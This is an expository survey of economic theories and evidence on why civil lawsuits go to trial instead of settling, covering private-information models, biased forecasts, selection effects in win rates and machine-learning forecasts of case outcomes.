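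Kathryn Spier analysed this problem in 1992 with a model in which an uninformed plaintiff can make a series of demands before a fixed trial date. If negotiating costs nothing, all the real bargaining takes place in the last round. If each round costs the plaintiff something, the plaintiff also has a reason to settle at once. Settlements then cluster at the beginning and just before the trial.

Daughety's survey covers several attempts to check this against real cases. Gary Fournier and Thomas Zuehlke found that the timing of settlements in American federal lawsuits from 1979 to 1981 was consistent with simulations of Spier's model. In France, where only about a quarter of cases settled, Bruno Deffains and Myriam Doriat found a rush of settlements before the deadline for some types of case and some courts but not others.

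Daniel Kessler studied American claims for injuries in car accidents and found that they took longer to settle in states that add interest to an award for the time before judgment. About half the states do this, to keep defendants from gaining by stalling. Private information could explain the delay. Interest increases both the amount at stake and the spread of possible awards, so the uninformed side has more to gain by holding out.

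### When both sides have private information

In most lawsuits, each side knows something useful. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives the example of an employee who sues for discrimination after losing a job. The employee may know more about how the supervisor behaved, and the employer may know more about how the employee's work compared with others'.

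Urs Schweizer built an early model of this kind in 1989. In it, each side privately receives either good or bad news about the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the defendant makes an offer. *Settlement Negotiations with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Daughety and Reinganum, 1992) allows many more possibilities than good or bad news. The plaintiff knows the damages and the defendant knows the probability of being found liable, so each side knows one of the two numbers that are multiplied to get the expected judgment.

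The result combines the two standard models. The side that makes the proposal reveals its own information through the amount it names, as in signaling. The proposal also screens the other side, which refuses it and goes to trial if its case is strong enough. Daughety and Reinganum also found that the number of trials generally depends on which side makes the proposal, even though the two sides' positions are nearly symmetrical.

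In *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman, 2003), each side has an imperfect estimate of the judgment, and both name a sum at the same time, so neither gets to make the final offer. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, they settle halfway between the two sums. Otherwise they go to trial. Because each side's sum affects the settlement amount, each is tempted to hold out for a slightly better deal, and some cases that could have settled go to trial.

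In these models, one side's information usually reveals nothing about what the other side knows. Klerman and colleagues point out that real litigants often draw on the same witnesses and documents. They take the Priest-Klein model and let each side reason about what the other has probably seen. When the plaintiff makes the final demand, plaintiffs with low enough estimates all ask for the same low sum, which every defendant accepts. Above a certain estimate, the demand jumps and then rises with the estimate, and some defendants refuse. Close cases remain the most likely to go to trial.

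Robert Gertner and Geoffrey Miller argued in 1995 that if the two sides can't credibly tell each other their estimates, those estimates are themselves a kind of private information. This makes the two explanations of trial much closer. The remaining dispute is whether the two sides began with the same prior.

### The objection to take-it-or-leave-it offers

People in real negotiations make counteroffers, but the standard models usually allow only one proposal and one answer. This gives the proposer unusual power, and a critic could reasonably suspect that it causes the trials in these models.

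Daughety and Reinganum defend modeling a single round of bargaining because formal proposals cost money to prepare and evaluate, and court dates are hard to move, so the last proposal before the trial matters most. Gyu Ho Wang, Jeong-Yoo Kim and Jong Goo Yi instead let the two sides take turns making offers for as long as they liked, with an uninformed defendant going first, and got the same kind of settlement as in the single-offer screening model. In a 1993 model, Daughety and Reinganum let both sides choose when to propose. Both proposed at once, but their payoffs matched those of one of the standard models. Daughety describes these results as limited support for the single-round model.

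A stronger defence would show that trials persist under any procedure. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem proves a similar result for sales in which the buyer and seller each privately know what an object is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more.

It is hard to get both the buyer and the seller to report their values honestly. A buyer who can affect the price by understating the object's value will do so. Charging the buyer the seller's value can remove that temptation, because the buyer can't influence it. For the same reason, the seller should receive the buyer's value. If the object is worth 70 to the buyer and 50 to the seller, the buyer pays 50, the seller receives 70, and someone else has to supply the remaining 20. When both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, even the best procedure without outside money fails to produce a sale whenever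 the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 25.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to lawsuits, because the two sides' estimates are correlated and because a settlement always saves the cost of a trial, so a deal is certainly worthwhile. But private information can still make some trials unavoidable. Suppose, in the running case, that the claim is worth 200 and only the defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning. If a procedure always produced a settlement, every defendant would report whatever led to the smallest payment, so all defendants would have to pay the same sum. A defendant with a 20% chance of losing will pay no more than 40 + 10 = 50. The plaintiff expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a trial and won't agree to less, so no single sum satisfies both, however many rounds of offers they exchange.

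With a claim of 100, both limits are 30, so a procedure that fixed the settlement at 30 would avoid every trial. The critic is therefore right about the original example, where half the cases go to trial because the plaintiff can name a final price. But when the stakes are large compared with trial costs, private information alone is enough to cause trials.

### The remedy: evidence the other side can check

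If private information causes trials, the remedy is disclosure in a form that the other side can verify. For example, a defendant might prove that its chance of losing at trial is 20% with a maintenance log that the plaintiff's own expert can examine. The plaintiff can then distinguish that defendant from those who merely claim a 20% chance. Once the plaintiff knows the true chance, a bargaining range exists and the plaintiff no longer needs to screen defendants.

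Whether anyone will volunteer the proof depends on who makes the final proposal. In the signaling example, a plaintiff with a claim worth 60 expects to get about 53. With proof, it could demand 70 and get it, so the proof is worth about 17. In the screening example, a defendant with a 20% chance of losing expects to lose 30 at trial. If it proves its case, the plaintiff will demand 30, so the defendant gains nothing from the proof and won't pay for it. Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino reached the same conclusion in 2005 for a plaintiff who can pay to reveal the damages. The plaintiff may do so when it makes the demand, but never when the defendant makes the offer.

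Parties reveal much more of their private information if proof is free. In a 1989 model by Steven Shavell, the plaintiff knows the damages and can show evidence of them before the defendant makes an offer. Plaintiffs with large losses show their evidence. The defendant concludes that those who stay silent have small losses and offers them a correspondingly small sum, which they accept, so every case settles. But if some plaintiffs have large losses they can't prove, they are silent too. The defendant's offer to the silent group is then too low for some of its members, who go to trial. Compulsory discovery can make unwilling parties disclose the evidence they have, but it doesn't help plaintiffs who have no proof.

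Two equally ignorant sides may also have good reason to stay ignorant. In Daughety and Reinganum's 1993 model, both sides can pay an expert to find out the relevant fact before they negotiate. Neither does, because they can settle without knowing it, and they might end up at trial if only one of them knew.

For facts that nobody can prove, Gertner and Miller proposed a settlement escrow, in which the plaintiff submits a demand and the defendant submits an offer to a neutral third party. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, both sides must settle for the average of the two. If not, the third party tells them only that the offer was below the demand. This lets a plaintiff name a modest sum without the defendant taking it as evidence of a weak case and offering less. Linda Babcock and Claudia Landeo tested the idea in a 2004 experiment in which only the plaintiffs knew their damages.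 Pairs who used the escrow settled more often, sooner, and for amounts closer to the true damages than pairs who bargained by demand and counteroffer.

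## The view that some disputes will not settle whatever the parties know

Suppose both sides of the running case know every relevant fact and agree that the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning. Neither conflicting forecasts nor private information can then explain a trial, and the parties should settle for something between 30 and 50. They may still fail to settle, because some obstacles to a deal don't depend on what the parties know.

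### Precedent and reputation

Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, divided litigants into one-shotters, who rarely go to court, and repeat players, who fight many similar cases. Someone hurt in a car accident is usually a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. The insurer has little at stake in any single claim, but *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead* points out that if it gives in too easily, it may face higher demands in the next case.

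Suppose the defendant in the running case is an insurer, and going to trial would give it a reputation for toughness worth 25 in later negotiations, whether it wins or loses. A trial would then cost it 50 − 25 = 25 on average, so it will pay no more than 25 to settle. The plaintiff still wants at least 30. No sum suits both sides, because the insurer's gain of 25 is more than the 20 the two sides would together spend on the trial. If the reputation were worth only 15, the two sides could still settle for 30 to 35.

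A precedent, meaning a ruling that guides later decisions, can help or hurt the insurer. Suppose a win would save it 75 in later cases and a defeat would cost it an extra 50. With a 60% chance of winning, the insurer values the precedent at 45 − 20 = 25 on average, which again closes the settlement range. If the plaintiff had a 70% chance of winning, the precedent would be worth 22.5 − 35 = −12.5 to the insurer, which would pay up to 92.5 to settle instead of 80. Yeon-Koo Che and Jong Goo Yi found the same reversal in a 1993 model that Daughety describes. A defendant who expects a second lawsuit is less willing to settle the first if it will probably win that case, and more willing if it will probably lose.

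Galanter thought these motives had limits, since no repeat player can afford to fight every case. He also noted that organisations act through employees with interests of their own. Insurers took some large claims to trial even though settling would have been better for the company, because a settlement would have put the responsible employee's career at risk.

Keeping a settlement secret can protect a party's reputation. If the insurer's only worry is that other claimants will hear that it paid, a confidential settlement removes that worry, and the parties can again settle in the range of 30 to 50. But a private agreement can't create a precedent, so a party that wants one still has a reason to refuse every offer.

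### Indivisible prizes and holdouts

Suppose the dispute is about a painting that each side values at 100, with the same odds and costs as before. Half a painting is worth nothing, so if no money can change hands, a settlement must give one side the whole painting. The plaintiff won't give it up for nothing, because a trial is worth 30 to the plaintiff on average. The defendant won't hand it over, because that would cost 100 and a trial would cost only 50 on average. A fair compromise would be worth between 30 and 50 to the plaintiff, but the only possible settlements are worth 0 or 100.

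The usual reply is that a side payment solves the problem, since the defendant can keep the painting and pay 40. Fearon makes a similar point about states, which can trade one issue for another, take turns or draw lots. A lottery that gives the plaintiff the painting 40% of the time would offer both sides the same gamble as a trial and save them 20. The lottery works only if the loser honours the result, but litigants can usually ask a court to enforce their agreement.

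Indivisibility therefore explains few lawsuits by itself. It remains an obstacle to settlement when the side that would keep the prize has no money to compensate the other, or when one side refuses to put a price on the prize, as a parent might in a custody dispute.

A deal can also fail because it needs too many people to agree. Suppose two people hurt in the same accident each claim 100 from an insurance policy that pays at most 100 in total. Their evidence is identical, so they will either both win or both lose, and the chance that they win is 40%. Each trial costs the plaintiff 2 and the insurer 2. If both cases go to trial, each plaintiff expects 40% of 50, minus 2, which is 18. The insurer expects to pay 40 in damages and 4 in trial costs, which is 44.

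Settlements of 20 each would leave all three better off. But if a plaintiff expects the other to accept 20, going to trial for the remaining 80 is worth 32 − 2 = 30. To get both to settle, the insurer would have to offer each about 27, or 54 in total, which is more than two trials would cost it. Kathryn Spier showed in 2002 that when a defendant can't pay everyone, closely linked claims can all go to trial even if nobody has private information. Here the insurer could avoid trial by offering 20 each on the condition that both plaintiffs accept, because a plaintiff who refused would then expect only 18.

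### Suits brought for their settlement value

Some plaintiffs sue with no intention of going to trial. These suits usually end with the defendant paying or the plaintiff dropping the case, so they add few trials directly. But they show that a settlement can differ from the verdict even when both sides know what the verdict would be.

David Rosenberg and Steven Shavell explained in 1985 how this could work. Suppose again that a plaintiff has a 5% chance of winning and that a trial is worth −5 to them. Filing the claim is free. A defendant who ignores it loses by default, and responding costs 6. The defendant knows that the plaintiff would drop the case after a response, but would still rather pay 5 to settle than spend 6 on a response.

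Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, doubted that this accounts for most such suits, because defendants often have to spend very little before the plaintiff must spend too. In his model, the defendant can't tell which plaintiffs are bluffing. Suppose a trial costs each side 10, and a genuine claim is worth between 0 and 40 to the plaintiff after costs, with every value equally likely. If all claims were genuine, the defendant's best offer would be 20, and half the plaintiffs would refuse it and go to trial. If a fifth of plaintiffs were bluffing, the best offer would fall to 10, because any increase would also go to bluffers, who would have dropped their claims for nothing. Three-quarters of the genuine plaintiffs would then go to trial. If a third were bluffing, the defendant would offer nothing.

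Disclosure helps with this kind of suit, and Bebchuk expected discovery to make bluffing harder. A defendant who has the private information may volunteer it. *Judgment-Contingent Commitments* (Lavie and Tabbach, 2020) cites a 2017 model by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino. In that model, a defendant who can prove that a claim isn't worth trying has a strong reason to pay for the proof, because the plaintiff's threat to sue is then no longer credible.

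In 1996 Bebchuk described another way to profit from a weak claim, without private information. Suppose the expected judgment is 12 and each side would spend 16 on the case, in two stages of 8. The plaintiff would lose 4 by going through both stages. But once the plaintiff has spent the first 8, continuing to trial is worth 12 − 8 = 4, so the threat to continue is believable. The defendant would then pay up to 20 to avoid trial, and if they split the difference between 4 and 20, they settle for 12. Spending 8 to reach a settlement of 12 is also worthwhile, so the plaintiff's threat is believable from the start and the defendant settles at once.

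Warren Schwartz and Abraham Wickelgren objected in 2009 that the defendant needn't split the difference. If the two sides can exchange offers indefinitely, the defendant can keep offering 4, the least that the plaintiff would accept at the second stage. The plaintiff would then have to spend 8 to get 4, so the threat would no longer be credible. The objection is weaker if there is a deadline and the plaintiff might make the last offer.

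Rosenberg and Shavell proposed in 2006 that defendants should be able to ask the court in advance not to enforce any settlement of a claim against them. A plaintiff who wanted only a settlement would then have no reason to sue. But a defendant who used this power and later learned that the claim was strong could not settle it.

### Bias from identical evidence

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran an experiment in 1995 to test whether people with the same evidence make the same forecast (described in Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000, knowing that their opponents had the same pages. Each person predicted what a judge who had read the testimony would award, with a bonus for coming within $5,000.

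The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle. They made sealed bids every five minutes, and each time they failed to agree, each side owed another $5,000 in legal fees, up to $25,000. The experimenters scaled these sums down so that $10,000 in the case was worth $1. If a pair never settled, the plaintiff received the judge's actual award of $30,560.

In one experiment, some people learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had made their predictions. Pairs who knew their roles from the start were less likely to settle. Private information can't explain the difference, because neither side had any. Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got results largely in line with the original (*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, 2019).

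In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same case with 49 pairs of business students to look for a cure. They asked some of the students to list the weaknesses of their own side before making their predictions.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average amount by which the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
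| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |

In the researchers' earlier experiments, warning people about the bias didn't work. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought that they themselves were immune.

Students bargaining for points towards a grade may behave differently from real litigants. But Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of similar biases among experienced trial lawyers and teachers' contract negotiators. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania that found the bias in real negotiations.

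Supporters of the forecasting view can reply that this is still a case of conflicting forecasts, since a gap between the two estimates prevents settlement whatever its cause. That seems right, but this kind of gap is harder to remedy. Both sides already had all the evidence, so disclosure would add nothing, and a biased plaintiff may dismiss a neutral forecast as unfair. In the 1995 experiment, people who made their predictions before they knew which side they were on were less biased. This suggests that parties may find it easier to accept a forecaster if they choose one before any dispute arises.

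The gap in forecasts also doesn't explain every failure. Among the pairs who failed to settle in the 1997 experiment, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $41,800. That is less than the $50,000 in fees that a pair saved by settling in the first round instead of never settling, so at least some of these pairs began with a bargaining range and didn't use it. Babcock and Loewenstein found that people are also biased about what would be fair. Someone may reject an offer as unfair even after accepting the odds, and the forecasting view's reply doesn't remove this obstacle.

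### Refused offers and later verdicts

Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, compared each side's last settlement proposal with the result in 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration between 2002 and 2005. They counted a "decision error" whenever a party refused an offer and then did no better at trial.

Plaintiffs made this error in 61.2% of cases and defendants in 24.3%. In the remaining 14.5%, the award fell between the offer and the demand. The error cost defendants an average of $1.14 million, compared with $43,100 for plaintiffs. Three earlier studies of California cases, going back to 1981, found similar error rates.

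These rates don't show that the parties forecast badly, because every trial can contain an "error" even when both sides know the exact odds. Suppose the plaintiff in the running case refuses 25 and the defendant refuses to pay 55. In the 60% of trials that the plaintiff loses, the plaintiff would have done better to take the 25. In the other 40%, the defendant pays 100 and would have done better to pay 55.

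Averages across all the cases are more informative. Kiser and colleagues' figures imply that the final offer averaged about $112,000, the award about $536,000 and the final demand about $667,000. Before legal costs, then, plaintiffs gained on average by refusing the offers, and defendants gained by refusing the demands. A few very large awards heavily influence these averages. The data also can't show whether the lawyer or the client misjudged a case, or whether the lawyer kept an unwelcome forecast from the client.

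The same literature gives little support to the idea that people go to trial mainly for their day in court. Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers about cases that had gone to trial, and only three mentioned a desire for vindication.

### Trials that are worth their cost

A trial can also be the better outcome for both sides. Suppose the running case concerns a boundary, and a settlement would leave the parties free to quarrel about it again. If a ruling would save each of them 12 in future disputes, the plaintiff wants at least 42 to settle and the defendant will pay at most 38. They go to trial, which costs them 20 in total and saves them 24. In *Why go to court?*, McBride, Skaperdas and Tsai (2018) model such disputes, in which agreements can't cover everything that may happen later. They show that fully informed parties can rationally go to court, and that the trial can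 be efficient for society, when the ruling makes property rights more secure.

Rulings also benefit people outside the case. Daughety notes that case law may need some trials to develop, and that the prospect of a trial can make people take more care. Suppose a ruling in the running case would settle a doubtful point of law and save 50 later pairs of litigants 1 each. The trial would cost 20, but the plaintiff and defendant would receive none of the 50 saved, so they would settle and the court would never make the ruling. Forecasts also depend on such rulings, because nobody can predict how courts will treat a new question without some decisions to learn from.

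This argument justifies only some trials. Galanter observed that only a small fraction of lawsuits involve any disagreement about what the rules are or should be. He also expected repeat players to influence which of those cases set precedents by settling the ones likely to go against them and fighting the ones likely to help. The US Solicitor General, who decides which of the federal government's defeats to take to the Supreme Court, approved a tenth of the possible appeals, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of their defeats. One-shotters have little reason to resist this selection, because a good offer is worth more to them than a rule they will probably never use again.

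## Which cases reach trial, and which view they support

When repeat players settle the cases likely to go against them and fight the rest, the cases that reach trial differ from those that don't. Economists call such a systematic difference a selection effect. Conflicting forecasts and private information should also produce selection effects, but different ones, so researchers have searched court records for evidence of which explanation is right.

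### The rival predictions

If trials happen because the two sides forecast different outcomes, close cases are the most likely to go to trial. When both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs' win rate should also approach 50% as trials become rarer.

In models with private information, by contrast, the better-informed side generally wins more often at trial, as Keith Hylton showed in 1993. In the screening example, only the defendant knows the plaintiff's chance of winning, which ranges from 20% to 60%. Plaintiffs would win 40% of cases if all went to trial, but they win only 30% of actual trials because the defendants with the best cases refuse to settle.

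In this example, making trials rarer moves the plaintiffs' win rate further from 50%. If trial cost each side 15, only a quarter of cases would go to trial, and plaintiffs would win 25% of them instead of 30%, because only the defendants with the strongest cases would still be willing to go to court.

If only the plaintiff knows the chance of winning, the defendant makes the offer, and trial costs each side 10, the defendant's best offer is 30. Plaintiffs with more than a 40% chance refuse it, and they win 50% of their trials. A researcher who saw only that 50% figure might take it as support for the Priest-Klein model, even though private information caused all of these trials.

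Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that any win rate is possible in such models, depending on the mix of cases. If plaintiffs' chances of winning in the original example ranged from 60% to 100%, half the cases would still go to trial, but plaintiffs would win 70% of them.

### Comparing tried cases with settled ones

The most direct test is to compare the merits of tried and settled cases, which is hard because settled cases rarely leave a record of who deserved to win.

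For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the doctors rated their confidence that a medical error had caused the injury, and a rating of 4 or more counted as an error. Trial verdicts resolved 10% of the claims with an error and 23% of the claims without an error. Plaintiffs won 43% of the verdicts in the error cases and 9% in the others.

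Defendants therefore tended to settle claims they deserved to lose and fight those they deserved to win. This fits the private information view, since a doctor usually knows more than the patient about what went wrong. Selection also seems to have moved the win rate away from 50%. Plaintiffs won 50 of these 208 trials, or 24%. If every claim had gone to trial, and the separate win rates for claims with and without an error had stayed the same, plaintiffs would have won about 31%.

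But doctors also have reputations to protect. If a doctor loses more from a defeat than the patient gains, the Priest-Klein model also predicts that doctors will mostly fight the claims they expect to win. *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"* (Studdert and Mello, 2007) gives the forecasting view some further support. In the same 1,452 claims, outcomes that didn't match the merits were more likely when reviewers thought the question of error was a close call.

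The reviewers could see how each claim had ended, which weakens the evidence. A reviewer who knew that a jury had cleared the doctor may have been more likely to conclude that there was no error, which could explain part of the gap between 10% and 23%. When second reviewers independently rated a tenth of the files, they agreed only moderately with the first reviewers about whether there had been an error.

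Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* uses records that don't require later reviewers. In thirteenth-century England, victims or their relatives could prosecute crimes themselves and settle with the accused for a payment. After 1239, royal judges often ignored these settlements and sent the accused to trial anyway. The judges didn't need the prosecutor's help, because the jurors were local men who were supposed to know the facts already.

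In 1247, for example, a man named John withdrew his accusation that Ivo Quarel had struck him with a hatchet and had him falsely imprisoned. The jurors told the judges that the two had settled, and then found Ivo guilty. He had to promise the king 40 marks, roughly $40,000 in 2011 money.

Juries found defendants guilty as charged in 82% of settled cases, but in only 37% of the cases that prosecutors took to trial. Klerman and Lee swap these two figures in their survey. Juries declared defendants innocent in 74% of the cases that prosecutors dropped without settling.

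Here too, defendants with bad cases settled and those with good cases fought. Defendants knew whether they had committed the crime, but they also had more at stake, because a guilty defendant paid a fine to the king, none of which went to the prosecutor. Klerman concludes that the results fit both the Priest-Klein model and models of private information. Many of the records lack a verdict or don't show whether the parties settled, and some jurors may have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. The gap is still large under what Klerman considers the most plausible assumptions about the missing information.

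Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found almost no selection, using the statements that New York lawyers file when a case ends. The average settlement was very close to the average judgment, counting plaintiffs' defeats as zero, and the two sets of amounts had a similar spread. In the screening example, by contrast, every settlement is for 50 and the average judgment is 30. All the existing models predict some selection, so Helland and colleagues built a new one that predicts none.

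This is a problem for the simple models, but it doesn't prove that settled and tried cases were alike. The sums of money being compared depend on both the damages and the chance of winning, so the averages could match even if tried cases had larger damages but a lower chance of success.

### Win rates and trial rates

Most researchers have no evidence about the merits of settled cases, so they study verdicts. Checking whether win rates get closer to 50% where trials are rarer is a better test than checking whether they equal 50%.

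Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, tested this hypothesis on American federal cases, grouped by type and by judge. In groups where about 10% of cases went to trial, plaintiffs won close to half of the trials, but where trials were more common, win rates were often far from 50%. Waldfogel then fitted the Priest-Klein model to these figures. The fitted model implied that plaintiffs had more at stake in contract and property rights cases, defendants had more at stake in tort cases (claims for injuries and other civil wrongs), and tort cases were the hardest to predict.

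In a 1998 article, Waldfogel compared federal cases that ended early with those that ended late. Win rates moved towards 50% as litigation went on. If one side had kept an information advantage, its win rate should have moved towards 100%.

This counts against models in which only one side has private information, but American discovery offers another explanation. If discovery gives both sides the same evidence, private information may have disappeared by the time of trial, though it could still have prevented settlement earlier in the case.

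Taiwan has no broad discovery, so private information should stay private longer there. Chang and Hubbard studied 476,709 civil cases that Taiwanese courts closed between 2010 and 2015. Plaintiffs won at least part of their claim in about 85% of the cases that judges decided. The records also give the amount of each claim, which American records seldom do reliably. The filing fee is about 1% of that amount, which gives plaintiffs a reason not to exaggerate it.

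Chang and Hubbard grouped the cases by court, procedure, year and type of dispute. In groups where the settlement rate was 10 percentage points higher, the win rate was about 2 points closer to 50%. But many of these cases were debt collection suits, about 70% of which end in a default judgment, usually because the defendant never responds. These suits have few settlements and very high win rates, for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. Without them, the effect was about half as large, and among claims above $75,000 it disappeared.

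The 2018 working paper presented these results as support for the Priest-Klein model. The published version, *New Empirical Tests for Classic Litigation Selection Models* (Chang and Hubbard, 2021), calls the support for the 50% prediction weak at best. The later assessment seems right, because the result depends heavily on which cases are in the sample.

They report stronger support for the Landes-Posner-Gould prediction that larger stakes make settlement less likely. The effect was small: outside debt collection, doubling the claim lowered the settlement rate by only about 1 percentage point. Leandra Lederman also found in 1999 that American tax cases with higher stakes were more likely to go to trial. But these findings don't favour conflicting forecasts over private information, because larger claims also lead to more trials in the screening example.

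Chang and Hubbard also tried to separate the two views by comparing types of dispute. Both sides of a contract dispute can usually see what the other did, while a tort defendant often knows more than the plaintiff about how careful the defendant was. Win rates were further from 50% in tort cases, as the private information view suggests, but the result reversed when they counted a partial victory as half a win.

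### Unequal stakes and weaker cases

In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller tested several possible reasons why plaintiffs' win rate at trial departs from 50%. When the defendant had more at stake, the win rate was 3.8% lower. Priest and Klein had predicted this direction, but the difference was only borderline significant. Other factors in the 1996 study included private information, disputes over damages instead of fault, and conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients. Most of these had significant explanatory power, which suggests that no single explanation covers all trials.

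In 1995, Peter Siegelman and John Donohue used recessions to test Priest and Klein's claim that one can't infer anything about the law or the quality of cases from win rates. They reasoned that workers who can't find another job are more likely to sue over discrimination, even when their cases are weak. If selection were as strong as Priest and Klein believed, the parties would settle the extra weak cases and the win rate at trial wouldn't change. It fell during recessions, which fits the view that settlement filters cases only partly. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) extends that view from the Priest-Klein model to the screening and signaling models.

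### Why win rates can't separate the views

The best-supported predictions are ones that the rival views share. Apart from the New York study, the evidence mostly shows that tried cases differ from settled ones. Larger stakes seem to make settlement less likely. The better-informed side won most of the trials in the malpractice and medieval studies, as Hylton's model predicts, but that side also had more at stake, so the Priest-Klein model can also explain the result.

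The 50% prediction has done worse, but its failures don't refute the forecasting view, because a supporter can always reply that the parties forecast badly or had unequal stakes. Researchers usually have to guess the stakes from the type of case. Shavell's result makes the private information view just as hard to refute. Gelbach's proofs imply that a finding that seems to favour one model can usually fit another under different assumptions about costs, stakes and information.

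### Forecasts in place of win rates

A win rate also doesn't show how strong the individual cases looked before trial. If plaintiffs win half of their trials, every case might have looked like it had a 50% chance of winning, or half might have looked like certain wins and half like certain losses. Only the first possibility would fit the Priest-Klein model.

In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) therefore replaced win rates with probabilities from an AI model trained on fifteen years of US Supreme Court filings, oral arguments and decisions. Stiglitz reports that the forecasts are well calibrated, so outcomes the model rates as 75% likely happen about 75% of the time. In the term that began in October 2024, the model predicted 82% of case outcomes correctly.

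The average predicted chance that the Court would reverse the lower court was 0.65. Most forecasts were in the middle of the range, and few cases looked certain to go either way. Stiglitz concludes that the forecasts largely support Priest and Klein, after allowing for the Court's tendency to take cases it wants to reverse.

The test covered only 56 cases, and the Court reversed in 41 of them. Predicting a reversal every time would have been right in 73% of cases, and the model's 82% accuracy amounts to just five more correct predictions. Without data from the oral arguments, its accuracy fell to 71%. Those arguments take place long after the parties have passed up most of their chances to settle, so the 82% figure overstates how accurately the parties could have predicted the outcome while bargaining.

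Even a perfectly calibrated forecast doesn't show that a case was close. A forecaster who gave every case this term a 73% chance of reversal would have been calibrated and would have identified no sure losers, however one-sided the cases were. Some of the mid-range forecasts may therefore reflect the model's limits. The model was right every time it was at least 75% confident, which suggests that some of those outcomes were more certain than its forecasts implied.

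The Court also chooses its own cases. Justices can leave easy questions to the lower courts, so the cases they hear might look uncertain even if settlement had no effect on which disputes remained. And ten of the cases concerned criminal procedure, where the parties can't settle for a sum of money.

Stiglitz suggests comparing forecasts for Supreme Court cases with forecasts for cases that ended in the courts of appeals. Comparing forecasts for settled and tried civil cases would test the theories more directly, provided that the forecasts used only evidence available during bargaining.

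### Data that could separate the views

In a 1990 laboratory experiment that controlled what each side knew, Linda Stanley and Don Coursey found that pairs settled more often when trials cost more and when the two sides had more precise estimates of the outcome. Both results fit the forecasting view, but the experiment didn't measure how often private information prevents settlement in real lawsuits.

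To find that out, researchers would need each side's own estimate, recorded before bargaining, the stakes, the trial costs, and an independent judgment of the merits of every case, including those that settled. In the screening example, the plaintiff's estimate never exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 points, the forecasting view's threshold for a trial, yet half the cases go to trial. If real cases often went to trial despite such small gaps, and the results matched one side's estimates much better than the other's, private information would be the better explanation.

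## Machine forecasts of judgments and their effect on settlement

Litigants rarely record what they expect a court to do, but machine-learning models can now use the documents in a court file to estimate how the case will end. If both sides believed such an estimate, it could become the shared forecast that should lead to settlement under the oldest explanation of trials. That depends on how accurate the forecasts are and how litigants use them.

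### Forecasting ordinary lawsuits

Most earlier attempts to predict court decisions dealt with supreme and appeals courts, left out cases that settled, or relied on facts that appear only in the final judgment. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid these problems. They randomly sampled 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and court orders. At each filing, their model estimates the probabilities that the plaintiff will win, that the plaintiff will lose, and that the parties will settle.

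A language model reads each document, answers a fixed list of questions about it and writes a short summary. Software then converts the text into numbers, so that similar documents get similar numbers, and finds the earlier cases that most resemble the current one. A second model combines the results of those cases with the type of dispute, the court, the parties, and the records of the judge and the law firms. Its inputs exclude the document that ends the case and anything else filed that day or later. The researchers trained this second model on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the latest 20%.

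The model's forecasts were correct 61% of the time. Always guessing settlement, the most common outcome in the test cases, would have been correct 45% of the time. When the model gave an outcome a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time for a plaintiff's win and 95% of the time for a plaintiff's loss, but it was that confident for only about one document in twenty. Forecasts in the middle of the probability range were right about half the time.

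The most useful information was how often plaintiffs had won similar cases. The identities of the judge and the law firms added little. Some of the errors may arise because the researchers' method counts a settlement as a loss for the plaintiff when it appears in the court file only as a dismissal.

A litigant weighing an offer needs to know the chance of winning if the case doesn't settle, which they can calculate from the model's forecast. If the model gives a 60% chance of settlement, 16% for a plaintiff's win and 24% for a loss, the plaintiff's chance of winning without a settlement is 16 out of 40, or 40%, as in the running case. But that is the win rate among similar cases that didn't settle, and selection may have made those stronger or weaker than the rest. The model also doesn't forecast how much a winning plaintiff would receive.

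### Why hard cases stay hard

Lera and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a forecast by its entropy. With probabilities p1, p2 and p3 for the three outcomes, the entropy is

−(p1 × log p1 + p2 × log p2 + p3 × log p3)

Entropy is zero when the model assigns a probability of 100% to one outcome, and reaches its maximum of about 1.10 when it assigns one third to each of the three outcomes. The forecast of 60%, 16% and 24% has an entropy of about 0.94.

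By this measure, injury and other tort cases are the easiest to predict, and disputes over business, property and intellectual property are the hardest. Waldfogel's fitted model had ranked tort cases as the hardest. The two findings may be compatible, because Waldfogel estimated how uncertain the parties were in cases that reached trial, while the newer study covers all filed cases.

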